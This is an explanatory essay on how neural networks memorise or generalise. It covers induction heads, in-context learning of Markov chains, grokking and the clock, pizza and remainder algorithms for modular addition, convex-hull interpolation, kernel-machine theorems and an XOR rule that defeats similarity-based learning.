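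The models' new errors also fit the rule. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, they became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, the models lost almost all of the benefit from context. They had no such experiments for their largest models, so their suggestion that induction heads also account for most of the benefit there rested mainly on correlations.

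Later experiments support part of that suggestion. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), all the induction heads were removed from three language models that were predicting artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. However, learning a task from a few examples in the prompt seems to depend more on other heads. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), performance on such tasks suffered more from removing "function-vector" heads, which carry information about the task that the examples demonstrate, than from removing induction heads. Removing induction heads did more damage to the prediction of later tokens.

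A single network can also move from one kind of mechanism to the other during training. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), first-layer heads contributed directly to the predictions early on, perhaps through skip-trigrams. After induction heads formed in the second layer, the network reached 99.99% accuracy. Cutting the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output then lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

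### Recalling a known process or estimating a new one

A network that uses its context well may still be using it to look up something stored in its weights. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) designed a task that separates this kind of lookup from working out a new rule from the examples in the prompt. Each prompt contained up to 16 examples of a hidden rule, which multiplied each of eight input numbers by its own fixed coefficient, summed the products and added some random noise. The transformer had to predict the result for a new input. All the training prompts came from a fixed set of rules, and the researchers varied its size.

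There are two ideal methods for this task. One recalls the training rules and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

weight of stored rule i ∝ exp(−(sum of its squared errors on the examples)/2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The other, ridge regression, calculates a rule from the examples alone:

estimated rule = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X contains the example inputs, y contains their results and I is the identity matrix. No stored rule appears in this formula, so it works equally well on new ones.

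With up to about 64 training rules, the transformer matched the recall method and did poorly on new rules. With more rules, it moved towards ridge regression. Training on more sequences per rule brought the network closer to recall below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, and closer to ridge regression above it. The shift towards ridge regression above the threshold is surprising, because recall gives the lowest possible error on the training rules, which is the error that training reduces. The threshold was higher for larger networks.

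Gibson, Cui and Reddy used simpler data and also traced the circuits in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (April 2026). Their sequences came from Markov chains, processes in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Each chain had ten symbols, so a 10 × 10 matrix of probabilities described it completely. They trained two-layer transformers with MLPs on fresh sequences from a fixed set of chains and compared the predictions with four reference predictors. In the table, b is the current symbol, c is a possible next symbol and n is the number of symbols so far.

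| Predictor | How it uses the context | Probability of c |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | Counts single symbols | (times c occurred + 1)/(n + 10) |
| 2-Gen | Counts neighbouring pairs | (times c came after b + 1)/(times any symbol came after b + 10) |
| 1-Mem | Identifies the training chain from single symbols | Average of the chains' stored probabilities for c after b, weighted by how likely each chain makes the symbols |
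| 2-Mem | Identifies the training chain from neighbouring pairs | The same average, weighted by how likely each chain makes the pairs |

Suppose D makes up 6 of the 20 symbols so far. The current symbol is A, and D followed 6 of the 8 earlier appearances of A. 1-Gen gives D a probability of 7/30, or 23%, and 2-Gen gives it 7/18, or 39%. 2-Mem might give 90% of the weight to a stored chain in which D follows A 70% of the time and 10% to one in which D follows A 20% of the time, giving D a probability of 65%.

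The memorising predictors need less context to predict well, but they fail on chains outside the training set. Neither stores whole sequences, because the training sequences are new throughout. Each is closer to Chollet's database of programs, with one chain per entry.

Early in training, the networks matched 1-Gen. With fewer than about 94 training chains, they then moved to 1-Mem and gradually to 2-Mem. With more, they switched abruptly to 2-Gen and could predict sequences from new chains. Between about 94 and 7,000 chains, they lost this ability with further training as they drifted to 2-Mem, which has a lower penalty on the training chains. This is roughly the reverse of grokking, in which success on held-out data comes late. Gibson and colleagues expect 2-Gen to last indefinitely above about 7,000 chains, but they estimated that threshold by extrapolating from how long the switch took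 with fewer chains.

The circuits differed as well. Networks that matched 2-Gen had an induction head, which found all earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averaged what came after them. In networks that matched 2-Mem, the first layer encoded each neighbouring pair of symbols, and the second attention layer averaged these codes over the whole sequence to form a "task vector", a compact code for the chain that had probably produced the sequence. The last MLP layer used this vector and the current symbol to retrieve the stored probabilities. When the researchers inserted the task vector from a chain B sequence while the network was reading a sequence from chain A, the network predicted according to chain B.

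The same architecture can therefore hold a table of known processes or a procedure for estimating new ones, but the type of circuit does not fully determine which. Gibson and colleagues found that a simplified model with only the task-vector circuit could also predict new chains, provided the vector was large enough and the training chains were varied enough.

Gibson and colleagues explain the first threshold as a race between memorisation and the formation of the induction head, much as Song and Ye did for division. More chains take longer to memorise, but the induction head takes about the same time to form however many there are. The threshold roughly doubled when the researchers slowed the formation of the induction head, and rose about tenfold when they sped up memorisation by giving the network the identity of each chain. Lack of space cannot explain the threshold, because a set of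 94 chains contains 9,400 probabilities while the network has about 91,000 weights, and networks trained on somewhat more chains did eventually memorise them.

Close to the threshold, chance can determine how soon a network develops the general procedure. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on sequences from 94 chains, with the same architecture but different random seeds. Some soon developed the procedure, while others still had not after 50,000 training steps.

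## What does a network learn when it stops memorising?

Song and Ye's larger networks learned to divide even though they had room to store every training answer. Researchers have mostly studied what a network learns in such a case through a closely related task, addition modulo a prime number. Modulo 113, numbers wrap around at 113, so 100 + 50 is 37. The full addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries of about 6.8 bits each, or about 87,000 bits. The best-understood network has about 226,000 weights. At the 0.785 bits per weight that Song and Ye measured in similar networks, it could store the table twice.

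### A late jump on held-out problems

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of such a table and tested them on the rest. They gave each number its own arbitrary symbol, so the symbols themselves did not show a number's digits or that 5 comes after 4. They compare the task to solving a Sudoku puzzle.

One network was trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It answered that half almost perfectly within 1,000 training steps, but had very little success on the other half until about 100,000 steps, and became nearly perfect there only after almost a million. For a long time before this late jump in accuracy, which Power and colleagues named grokking, the network behaved like a lookup table.

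The wait grew quickly when the networks had less data. On a table for combining permutations of five objects, with 25% to 30% of the entries available for training, removing one more percentage point lengthened the wait by 40% to 50%. Weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, more than halved the amount of data the networks needed to generalise, compared with most of the other settings.

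In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113. It had four attention heads and 512 neurons. They trained it with strong weight decay on 30% of the possible input pairs, about 3,830 in all. It soon got all of these right, and after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%.

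### Adding on a circle

The method that Nanda and colleagues found adds numbers as angles on a clock face. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. Each hour is 30°, which puts 9 at 270° and 5 at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, the same direction as 60°, or two o'clock.

The network represents a number a by two quantities, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is the angle for each step of one. On the clock, w is 30°. It then combines the two numbers as in these trigonometric identities:

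cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 9 and 5, the cosines are 0 and −0.87 and the sines are −1 and 0.5. The first line gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°.

In the last step, every candidate answer c gets a score:

score of c = cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

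The correct answer always scores 1, but on a single circle the neighbouring answers score nearly as high. The network widens the gap by repeating the calculation with several values of w, called frequencies, and adding the scores. The table gives the scores for 9 + 5 when each step of one is a 150° turn on the second circle.

| Candidate c | Score with w = 30° | Score with w = 150° | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
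| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The correct answer's lead over the closest wrong answer grows from 0.13 to 1. The network for modulo 113 used five frequencies, w = 360° × k/113 with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With k = 1 alone, the correct answer would score 1 and the numbers next to it 0.998. Adding the five frequencies with equal weight gives the correct answer a score of 5 and its neighbours about −2.

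This method still includes a small lookup table, which gives the sines and cosines for each number. With five frequencies, it holds 113 × 10 = 1,130 values, compared with 12,769 entries in the full table. As in school addition, the entries are parts that many problems share, and later steps combine them.

Much of the evidence comes from the last steps of the network's computation. The output weights use only ten directions in the neurons' activity, one for the sine and one for the cosine of each of five frequencies. The formulas cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variation in activity along those directions. A sum of the five scoring cosines explained 95% of the variation in the final scores.

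Nanda and colleagues then intervened to check that the network depended on these quantities:

- When they removed all activity along the ten directions, the penalty −log p rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would have scored better, at 4.73.
- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores did serious damage, while removing other frequencies did none. When they removed everything except the five, the penalty fell by 70%.
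- They replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with values calculated from sines and cosines. The penalty rose by only 3%, and accuracy did not change.

If a network stored each answer separately, as in a lookup table, removing five particular frequencies should not break it, and removing all the others certainly should not improve it.

### Why the stored answers disappear

Nanda and colleagues also applied these interventions to copies of the network saved earlier in training. Removing the five frequencies should disable the addition circuit but leave most memorised answers intact, while keeping only those frequencies should do the reverse.

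For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing the frequencies did more and more damage even on the training pairs, so the network was moving from stored answers to the circuit. The full network's performance barely changed during this period on both training and held-out pairs. From 9,400 to 14,000 passes, the weights shrank sharply, the memorised answers faded and performance on held-out pairs jumped. The circuit had therefore formed well before the jump, but it could not have its full effect until the network lost its stored answers.

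Weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights during training, helps explain the change. Both solutions fit the training pairs, but the circuit does so with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. Memorising needs more weight for every extra pair, while the circuit needs the same amount however many pairs there are. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) credits Varma and colleagues with this account and reports that it correctly predicted two new effects. In ungrokking, a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorising when training continues on too few examples. In semi-grokking, which occurs when the two solutions need about the same amount of weight, the late improvement stops short of full accuracy.

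Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, though. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without it or some other way of restraining the weights, but Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run. The training procedure itself may sometimes have a similar effect. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. So a long delay depends a good deal on how researchers train a network. Nanda and colleagues found that the delay also disappears with enough training data.

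The size of the network matters as well. Song and Ye, who described a race between memorising and learning to divide, found that the time to memorise depended mainly on f, the share of the network's capacity that the answers would fill:

passes needed to memorise ≈ 12 × e^(11.1 f)

A network that needs a tenth of its capacity to memorise the answers does so in about 37 passes through the data, while one that needs half its capacity takes about 3,100. Larger networks memorise faster because the same data takes up a smaller fraction of their capacity. They also learn to divide faster, but that speed increases less steeply with size.

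A larger prime makes the table longer and slows memorisation. Song and Ye predicted from experiments with ten primes between 97 and 139 that, for primes above about 168, no size of network would memorise first in every run. At 193, 197 and 199, every size they tested had at least one run in ten without a delay. The prediction was approximate, because some sizes still showed a delay in all ten runs at 173, 181 and 191. The size at which the delay begins also shifts with the training settings, so forecasts need recalibrating for each setup.

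### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Networks may have more than one algorithm for addition on a circle. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. Their standard transformer seemed to use the method described above, which they call the clock. In another version, they fixed the attention so that it gave both numbers equal weight, whatever their values. Attention could then no longer multiply one number's sines and cosines by the other's, as the identities require, but the network still learned to add.

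It did so by finding the point halfway between the two numbers. On the clock face, the point halfway between 9 and 5 lies at 210°, half of the way from the centre to the edge. For 1 + 1, which also makes 2, the halfway point is at 30°, exactly opposite. All pairs that add up to 2 have halfway points on this same line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The network only has to work out which line is closest. The areas around the lines look like thin slices, so Zhong and colleagues call this method the pizza. It needs absolute values instead of products, and ordinary neurons can compute those easily. Its scores are

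score of c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the halfway point from the centre. The method therefore works best when a and b are close together on the circle and fails when they are opposite. On the clock face, 3 and 9 have their halfway point at the centre, and so do 1 and 7, so the halfway point can't be used to distinguish their sums, 0 and 8. Using several circles helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only the pizza network's main circle, its accuracy was 33%. With three circles, it reached 91% and the clock network reached 100%. They also trained new networks with more and more of the attention restored to the pizza design. As attention increased, the method these networks learned changed sharply from pizza to clock, though some may have mixed the two.

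Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are different methods. They studied hundreds of networks trained on the same task, and also examined a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock. In both designs, the signals entering the neurons depended on the sum of the two points on the circle, as in the pizza method. They conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". If they are right, the account of how Nanda's network combines two separate angles into the angle of the sum needs revising, but the circles at the start, the scoring at the end and the intervention results would still stand.

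McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, go further and argue that all these networks follow one abstract scheme based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets you identify a number from its remainders. Since 12 = 3 × 4, and 3 and 4 have no common divisor greater than 1, a number from 0 to 11 is fixed by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. For example, 9 + 5 = 14 leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases. Among the numbers from 0 to 11, 2, 5, 8 and 11 leave 2 when divided by 3, and 2, 6 and 10 leave 2 when divided by 4, so the answer modulo 12 is 2, the only number in both groups.

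Circles can do the same job. If each step around a circle is 120°, numbers 3 apart land on the same point, so the position gives the remainder after division by 3. Steps of 90° give the remainder after division by 4. Adding the scores from these two circles gives 2 a total of 2 and every other number at most 1.

This can only work approximately for 113, because 113 is prime. With k = 14, adding 1 moves a number 14/113 of a turn around the circle, so adding 8 moves it 112/113 of a turn, about 3° short of where it started. Numbers that are eight apart are therefore neighbours on the circle, and a number's position almost gives its remainder after division by 8. McCracken and colleagues call a run of these neighbours an approximate coset. Each neuron responds to one approximate coset, and the answer is the only number that fits well on every circle.

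They also calculated how many circles a network needs. If it picks m frequencies at random for addition modulo n, the correct answer beats every other one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, as long as

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this requires 4 frequencies for n = 113 and 12 for n = 1,000,000, while the full addition table grows from 12,769 entries to a trillion. In the trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of n.

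Part of the evidence for the remainder account comes from networks trained modulo 66, which tended to learn frequencies that give exact remainders. However, McCracken and colleagues also report that networks often learned only one exact frequency alongside several inexact ones. They found no meaningful difference between the neurons for exact and inexact frequencies, so they adopted the approximate version. It covers both clock and pizza circuits because it deliberately leaves out how the weights compute the result. Whether there is one algorithm or several therefore depends partly on how much detail the description includes, but none of these methods is a table of sums.

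Networks may also learn other methods. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular layout a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. But by Zhong and colleagues' strict measure, only 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the rest used lines or more complicated curves, which they left for later study. McCracken and colleagues found that waves described the neurons well in networks with up to four layers, so a network without neat circles in its number vectors might still use a similar method.

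### Networks that keep their tables

When the training data has no pattern, a network can only memorise it. In the simplest case, the network has one neuron for every training input, and you can read the lookup table directly from the weights. Each neuron's incoming weights pick out one input, and its outgoing weights give the answer for that input. When a network has fewer neurons than examples, the entries have to overlap and the table quickly becomes harder to read.

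Henighan, Carter and colleagues at Anthropic found such overlapping entries in toy models (*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, 2023). With little data, the models stored individual training examples. With more data, they stored features that many examples shared, and the change between the two produced double descent. According to a LessWrong post about the paper, Adam Jermyn found both kinds of entry in a single model whose training data included repeated examples.

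Even when the data follows a short rule and the network has plenty of examples, it may not find the rule. Power and colleagues trained networks on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97. Within their limit of 100,000 steps, the networks only memorised the training entries, even when these made up 95% of the table. Longer training or a different setup might have changed this.

Modular addition is also a favourable case for finding an algorithm. The networks are tiny, and Nanda and colleagues trained theirs for up to 40,000 passes over the same few thousand pairs, using weight decay to favour a compact solution. Their analysis took a lot of manual work, and they expect larger models to use more circuits on harder tasks. Some language models also represent numbers on circles, as a later section describes, but they do many other things as well.

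Another limitation of the task is that a network trained modulo 113 has no symbols for numbers above 112, so researchers can't test it on larger numbers, as they could with ordinary addition. Its held-out problems all come from the same table as its training problems. The evidence that the network learned an algorithm therefore comes mainly from what researchers found inside it, and the late jump in accuracy adds little. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, observed grokking in much simpler models, including linear regression. Kernel machines, which answer by weighting training examples by their similarity to the input, can also grok modular arithmetic.

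## Do networks only interpolate between their training examples?

Kernel machines fit the similarity version of the lookup-table claim exactly. Many people believe that neural networks work in much the same way, and say that networks "only interpolate". The word has several meanings. Some researchers say that a model interpolates when it fits all its training examples perfectly, which doesn't determine how it handles new inputs. In everyday use, interpolating means, more loosely, predicting a new case from nearby known ones. In the strict geometric sense, it means that a new input lies between the old ones, which you can check without examining the model.

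### Between the training points

The strict definition treats each input as a point in space. A grey image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 brightness values, so it is a point with 784 coordinates. A new point x counts as interpolation if it is a weighted average of the training points:

x = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₙxₙ, where no λ is negative and they add up to one

The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the training data. For two training points at 3 and 9 on a line, the hull is everything from 3 to 9. It contains 5 because 5 = ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 9. On a flat sheet, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Anything outside the hull counts as extrapolation.

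Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that, by this definition, interpolation almost never happens in data with more than about 100 dimensions. A new point lies outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training point in even one direction, and more dimensions mean more directions in which this can happen. They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull if the training set has more than 2^(d/2)/d points, and almost certainly outside if it has fewer. For 100 dimensions, that threshold is about 11 trillion points.

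Photographs do not fill a ball evenly. Pictures of a rotating cup, for instance, differ only in the angle of the cup. But even when Balestriero and colleagues used data from a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions, the training set had to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions to keep new points inside its hull. The size needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data. A circle is a one-dimensional curve, but it takes a plane to contain it, and a new point on a circle never lies in the hull of other points on the same circle.

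Real images behaved the same way. Balestriero and colleagues reduced the images in three standard collections to various numbers of pixels. The share of test images inside the training hull fell exponentially as the number of pixels rose, and was negligible well below the full pixel count. They also tested the internal activity of ResNet-18, an image classifier that summarises each image in 512 numbers. With ten of these numbers, chosen at random, at least 90% of test images lay inside the hull. With thirty, the share was 14% for handwritten digits and 1% or less for photographs. They concluded that falling outside the hull is a poor guide to whether a network will succeed, since networks classify such images well.

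Test images can lie outside the training hull and still be close to it. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that every test image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, lies outside the hull, but the average distance to it is only 10% of the hull's diameter.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that whether a point lies inside the hull depends on which coordinates you use. Suppose two neurons respond to an object's position, which is between 0 and 1. One responds most strongly at 0 and the other at 1, and each response falls off as e^(−distance²). Training points at 0 and 1 produce the activity pairs (1, 0.37) and (0.37, 1). A test point at 0.5 produces (0.78, 0.78), which is off the straight line between those pairs, since the line's midpoint is (0.68,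 0.68). The test point is therefore inside the hull if you measure position but outside it if you measure neural activity.

Bonnasse-Gahot looked for such underlying positions by training small classifiers on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, then using an autoencoder to compress the activity of their last hidden layer, which had 128 neurons. An autoencoder is a network that passes its input through a narrow middle layer and learns to reconstruct it from there. If the classifier works equally well with the reconstruction, the middle layer has kept the information the classifier needs. Four to eight numbers were enough, and in that compressed space most test images lay inside the training hull. The more accurate classifiers needed fewer numbers. Even so, closeness to training examples predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did. Bonnasse-Gahot concludes that typical networks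 do interpolate, and that good ones represent their data in a way that makes interpolation work.

Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that both sets of measurements can be right. The networks extrapolate by the hull definition, but they come close to interpolating within the curved, low-dimensional space they have learned. Freeborn also accepts that a neural network is literally a curve fitter. With the most common type of neuron, its output is a surface made of many flat pieces joined at the edges. But curve fitting can still capture a real regularity if the resulting model is more compact than a list of the data and predicts new cases.

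Interpolation in a late layer is weak evidence about how a network computed its answer. A network could add 47 and 85 by summing the digits and carrying, then represent the result as a position on a line. The position for 132 lies between those for 131 and 133, so the network interpolates in its last layer, even though it never used another sum to find the answer. Bonnasse-Gahot studied the layer just before the output, by which point the earlier layers of a good classifier have already grouped the images by category.

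### A theorem about trained networks

A more general argument for the similarity version comes from the mathematics of training. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved a theorem that covers networks of any design, including transformers. Gradient descent is the name for the usual training procedure of many small weight changes. If the changes are small enough, the trained network's output for a new input x is

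y(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

where the sum runs over the training examples xᵢ, K measures the similarity of two inputs, aᵢ is the influence of example i, and b is the output for x before training. The similarity measure is

K(x, x′) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(x′) dt

Here ∇y(x) is the gradient, which lists the rate at which the output for x changes as each weight in the network increases. The product of two gradients is large when the same changes to the weights would move both outputs in the same direction. Domingos calls K the path kernel because it adds up this product along the path the weights follow during training.

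The proof works by tracking how each training step changes the output for x. A step changes the weights to reduce the error on every training example, and the correction from each example also shifts the output for x. The size of the shift depends on the strength of the correction and on how similar x and the training example are at that point in training. The final output for x is therefore the starting output, b, plus all the shifts. Grouping the shifts by training example gives the formula, with aᵢ as the average strength of the corrections from example i.

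The simplest case is a model with one weight, y = wx, that starts at w = 0 and trains on a single example with input 2 and answer 6. Training raises w to 3. When w increases by one, the output for x increases by x, so the similarity of two inputs is their product. The training input has a similarity of 2 × 2 = 4 to itself, so the corrections must add up to 6 / 4 = 1.5 for its output to reach 6. A new input of 10 has a similarity of 10 × 2 = 20 to the training input, so the kernel formula gives 20 × 1.5 = 30, which matches the trained model's output of 3 × 10 = 30.

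Unlike an average, a sum weighted by similarity can therefore fall outside the range of the training answers. The one-weight model was trained only on the answer 6 and correctly extends the pattern to 30.

Domingos drew a much stronger conclusion from the theorem. On his account, a kernel machine "simply memorizes the data and uses it directly for prediction", and a deep network's weights are all its training examples superimposed. Running the network compares the new input with all of them at once. He argues that this casts doubt on the common view that deep networks discover new ways to represent data. In his view, the network's design fixes the available features in advance, and training only selects among them.

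The original theorem has two technical weaknesses. It is exact only for infinitely small training steps, and Domingos acknowledges that aᵢ and b depend on the new input, which they don't in an ordinary kernel machine. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, derived a version that is exact for networks of ordinary size and steps of ordinary length:

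y(x) = b + Σₛ Σᵢ aᵢₛ Kₛ(x, xᵢ)

This formula has a separate kernel Kₛ for each training step s. Within a step, it keeps the training examples' gradients fixed, as training does, and averages the new input's gradient over the straight line from the old weights to the new ones.

In general, the result is a collection of kernel machines, one for each training step. It reduces to a single kernel machine for classifiers trained with the penalty −log p, if log p is taken as the output, because the penalty then falls by exactly as much as the output for the correct answer rises. The untrained network must also give the same output for every input, which Bell and colleagues ensured by starting the last layer's weights at zero.

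For a small network that sorted points into three clusters, this formula reproduced the outputs to the limit of the computer's precision. For a classifier of handwritten digits, a close match required dividing each training step into 200 parts. With undivided steps, as in earlier versions of the formula, the match was poor.

Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extended the theorem to common training methods, such as Adam, that update the weights using small random batches of data. Their version describes the network's expected output, and its error shrinks in proportion to the step size. It assumes smoother neurons than many networks have. They interpret the result as a "feature-space memory", in which training stores information about the examples and the network retrieves it by similarity when given a new input.

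### What the similarity measure contains

The formula holds up well, but it doesn't follow that a network only compares examples. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in a footnote to *Why Do You Grok?* that any learning method is a kernel method if the kernel may depend on the training data. You can define the similarity of two inputs as the product of the trained model's answers to them. By that definition, a pocket calculator is a kernel machine with one stored example. If the example is 2 + 3 = 5, its similarity to 47 + 85 is 132 × 5 = 660, and multiplying by an influence of ⅕ gives the correct answer, 132. But the calculator had to add 47 and 85 to compute the similarity in the first place.

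The path kernel is less arbitrary, since it comes from the network's gradients and not from its final outputs. But gradients depend on the weights, which change throughout training, so the kernel reflects whatever the network is learning. If a network develops a circuit for addition, that circuit affects which inputs count as similar under the path kernel. The theorem applies equally to a network that stores its answers and to one that learns an algorithm, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

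Domingos could reply that the features still come from a function the designers fixed in advance. The designers did fix the function's general form, but that form allows an enormous range of features, and selecting the few that solve a problem may be all that people mean by discovering a representation. Domingos also notes that two inputs can be far apart and still have similar gradients, as the peaks of a sine wave can. Bell and colleagues observed something similar in their three-cluster network, where a training point's kernel value was not proportional to its distance from the new point. They conclude that most of the kernel's contribution measures a change in the network's internal representation.

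The formula also doesn't describe the steps a network takes to produce an answer. To evaluate it, Bell and colleagues had to save the weights after every training step and go back to all the training examples. The finished network has only its final weights. If an engineer copied those weights into a new network, it would give the same answers without having been trained on any examples.

Relying on similarity to training examples is a serious restriction when the measure of similarity is fixed. The measure is nearly fixed in extremely wide networks whose weights hardly move during training, because their gradients hardly change either. Mohamadi and colleagues studied this restriction in modular addition, for kernels (similarity measures) that are fixed before training and treat all number symbols alike. Such a kernel depends only on whether two problems share a number. For 9 + 5 modulo 12,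 the other problems containing 9 have every possible answer, and so do those containing 5, so they give little indication that the answer is 2.

Mohamadi and colleagues proved that a machine with such a kernel cannot generalise well unless it trains on at least a constant fraction of the table. Two-layer networks that keep their largest weights small need a share that shrinks as the table grows. For addition modulo a prime p, the number of training problems they need grows roughly as p^(5/3), while the table grows as p². The researchers also tracked the kernels of networks that grokked, and found that they hardly changed while the networks were fitting the training problems and changed drastically only afterwards. These networks therefore behaved much like fixed kernel machines while they memorised, but not when they learned to add.

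A kernel machine can learn to add as well, if something changes its similarity measure. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, demonstrated this with a method called a Recursive Feature Machine, which is not a neural network and does not use gradient descent. It repeats three steps:

1. Fit a kernel machine to the training examples.
2. Measure which changes to the inputs affect its outputs most, on average over those examples.
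3. Transform the inputs so that these changes count for more, and start again.

On arithmetic modulo 61, the machine answered every training problem correctly from the first round. Its accuracy on held-out problems stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100%.

What had changed was the feature matrix, a grid of numbers that determines how the machine compares two problems. In one version, the similarity of a + b and a′ + b′ is

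(xᵀMx′)²

where M is the matrix and x and x′ are lists of zeros and ones that record which numbers are in each problem. At the start, M only checks for matching numbers. Two problems have a similarity of 4 if both numbers match, 1 if one matches and 0 if neither does.

After training, part of M has a striped pattern in which each row is the row above shifted along by one place, so an entry there depends only on the difference between its row and column numbers. When the machine compares a + b with a′ + b′, it adds the entry for a − b′ to the entry for a′ − b and squares the result. These are the same entry exactly when the two problems have the same answer. Modulo 12, for example, 9 + 5 and 8 + 6 both make 2, and comparing them uses the entry for 9 − 6 = 3 and the entry for 8 − 5 = 3. Comparing 9 + 5 with 8 + 7 uses the entries for 2 and 3. If the entries are random, the square is larger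 on average when the same entry is used twice, so problems with the same answer tend to have a higher similarity.

The striped pattern seems to be all that the machine needs. Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs with a striped matrix of random numbers, and an ordinary kernel machine, which can't learn features, then solved held-out problems too. Two-layer neural networks developed the same pattern during training. When trained on 17.5% of the table, these networks didn't reach full accuracy in 3,000 passes through the data, but they reached it in a few hundred when the researchers first transformed the inputs with a random striped matrix. The researchers also proved that, in a simplified case, a kernel machine with striped features computes the same function as the trigonometric method that Nanda and colleagues found in a transformer.

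The similarity version is literally true of these machines, but they solve new problems only because their measure of similarity has come to depend on whether two problems have the same sum.

### When similar inputs have opposite answers

Another way to test the similarity version is to choose a task in which blending similar examples must give the wrong answer. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, did this with the XOR rule for three bits, which outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The full rule has eight entries. If the entry for 111 is missing, these seven remain:

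| Patterns | Bits that differ from 111 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 110, 101, 011 | 1 | 0 |
| 100, 010, 001 | 2 | 1 |
| 000 | 3 | 0 |

The correct output for 111 is 1, but its three nearest neighbours all have the output 0. Including the more distant patterns doesn't help. Suppose each pattern votes for its own output, with a strength of w₁, w₂ or w₃ depending on whether it differs from 111 in one, two or three bits. Then

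votes for 1 − votes for 0 = 3w₂ − 3w₁ − w₃

If closer patterns have at least as much weight as distant ones, the correct answer can never get more total weight than the wrong one. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, for example, the wrong answer gets 3.25 and the correct answer gets 1.5. The same problem arises whichever entry is missing, because changing any one bit reverses the output. Gray proved similar results for several standard methods, including common kernel machines and decision trees.

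Gray then trained two-layer transformers on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update together by a fixed rule. Here, each cell's next value is the XOR of the current values of the cell and its two neighbours. The rows had 101 cells with random starting values, and the networks predicted the next four rows. Wherever the missing pattern occurred, the training program ignored the prediction for that cell, so the networks were never directly corrected on that pattern.

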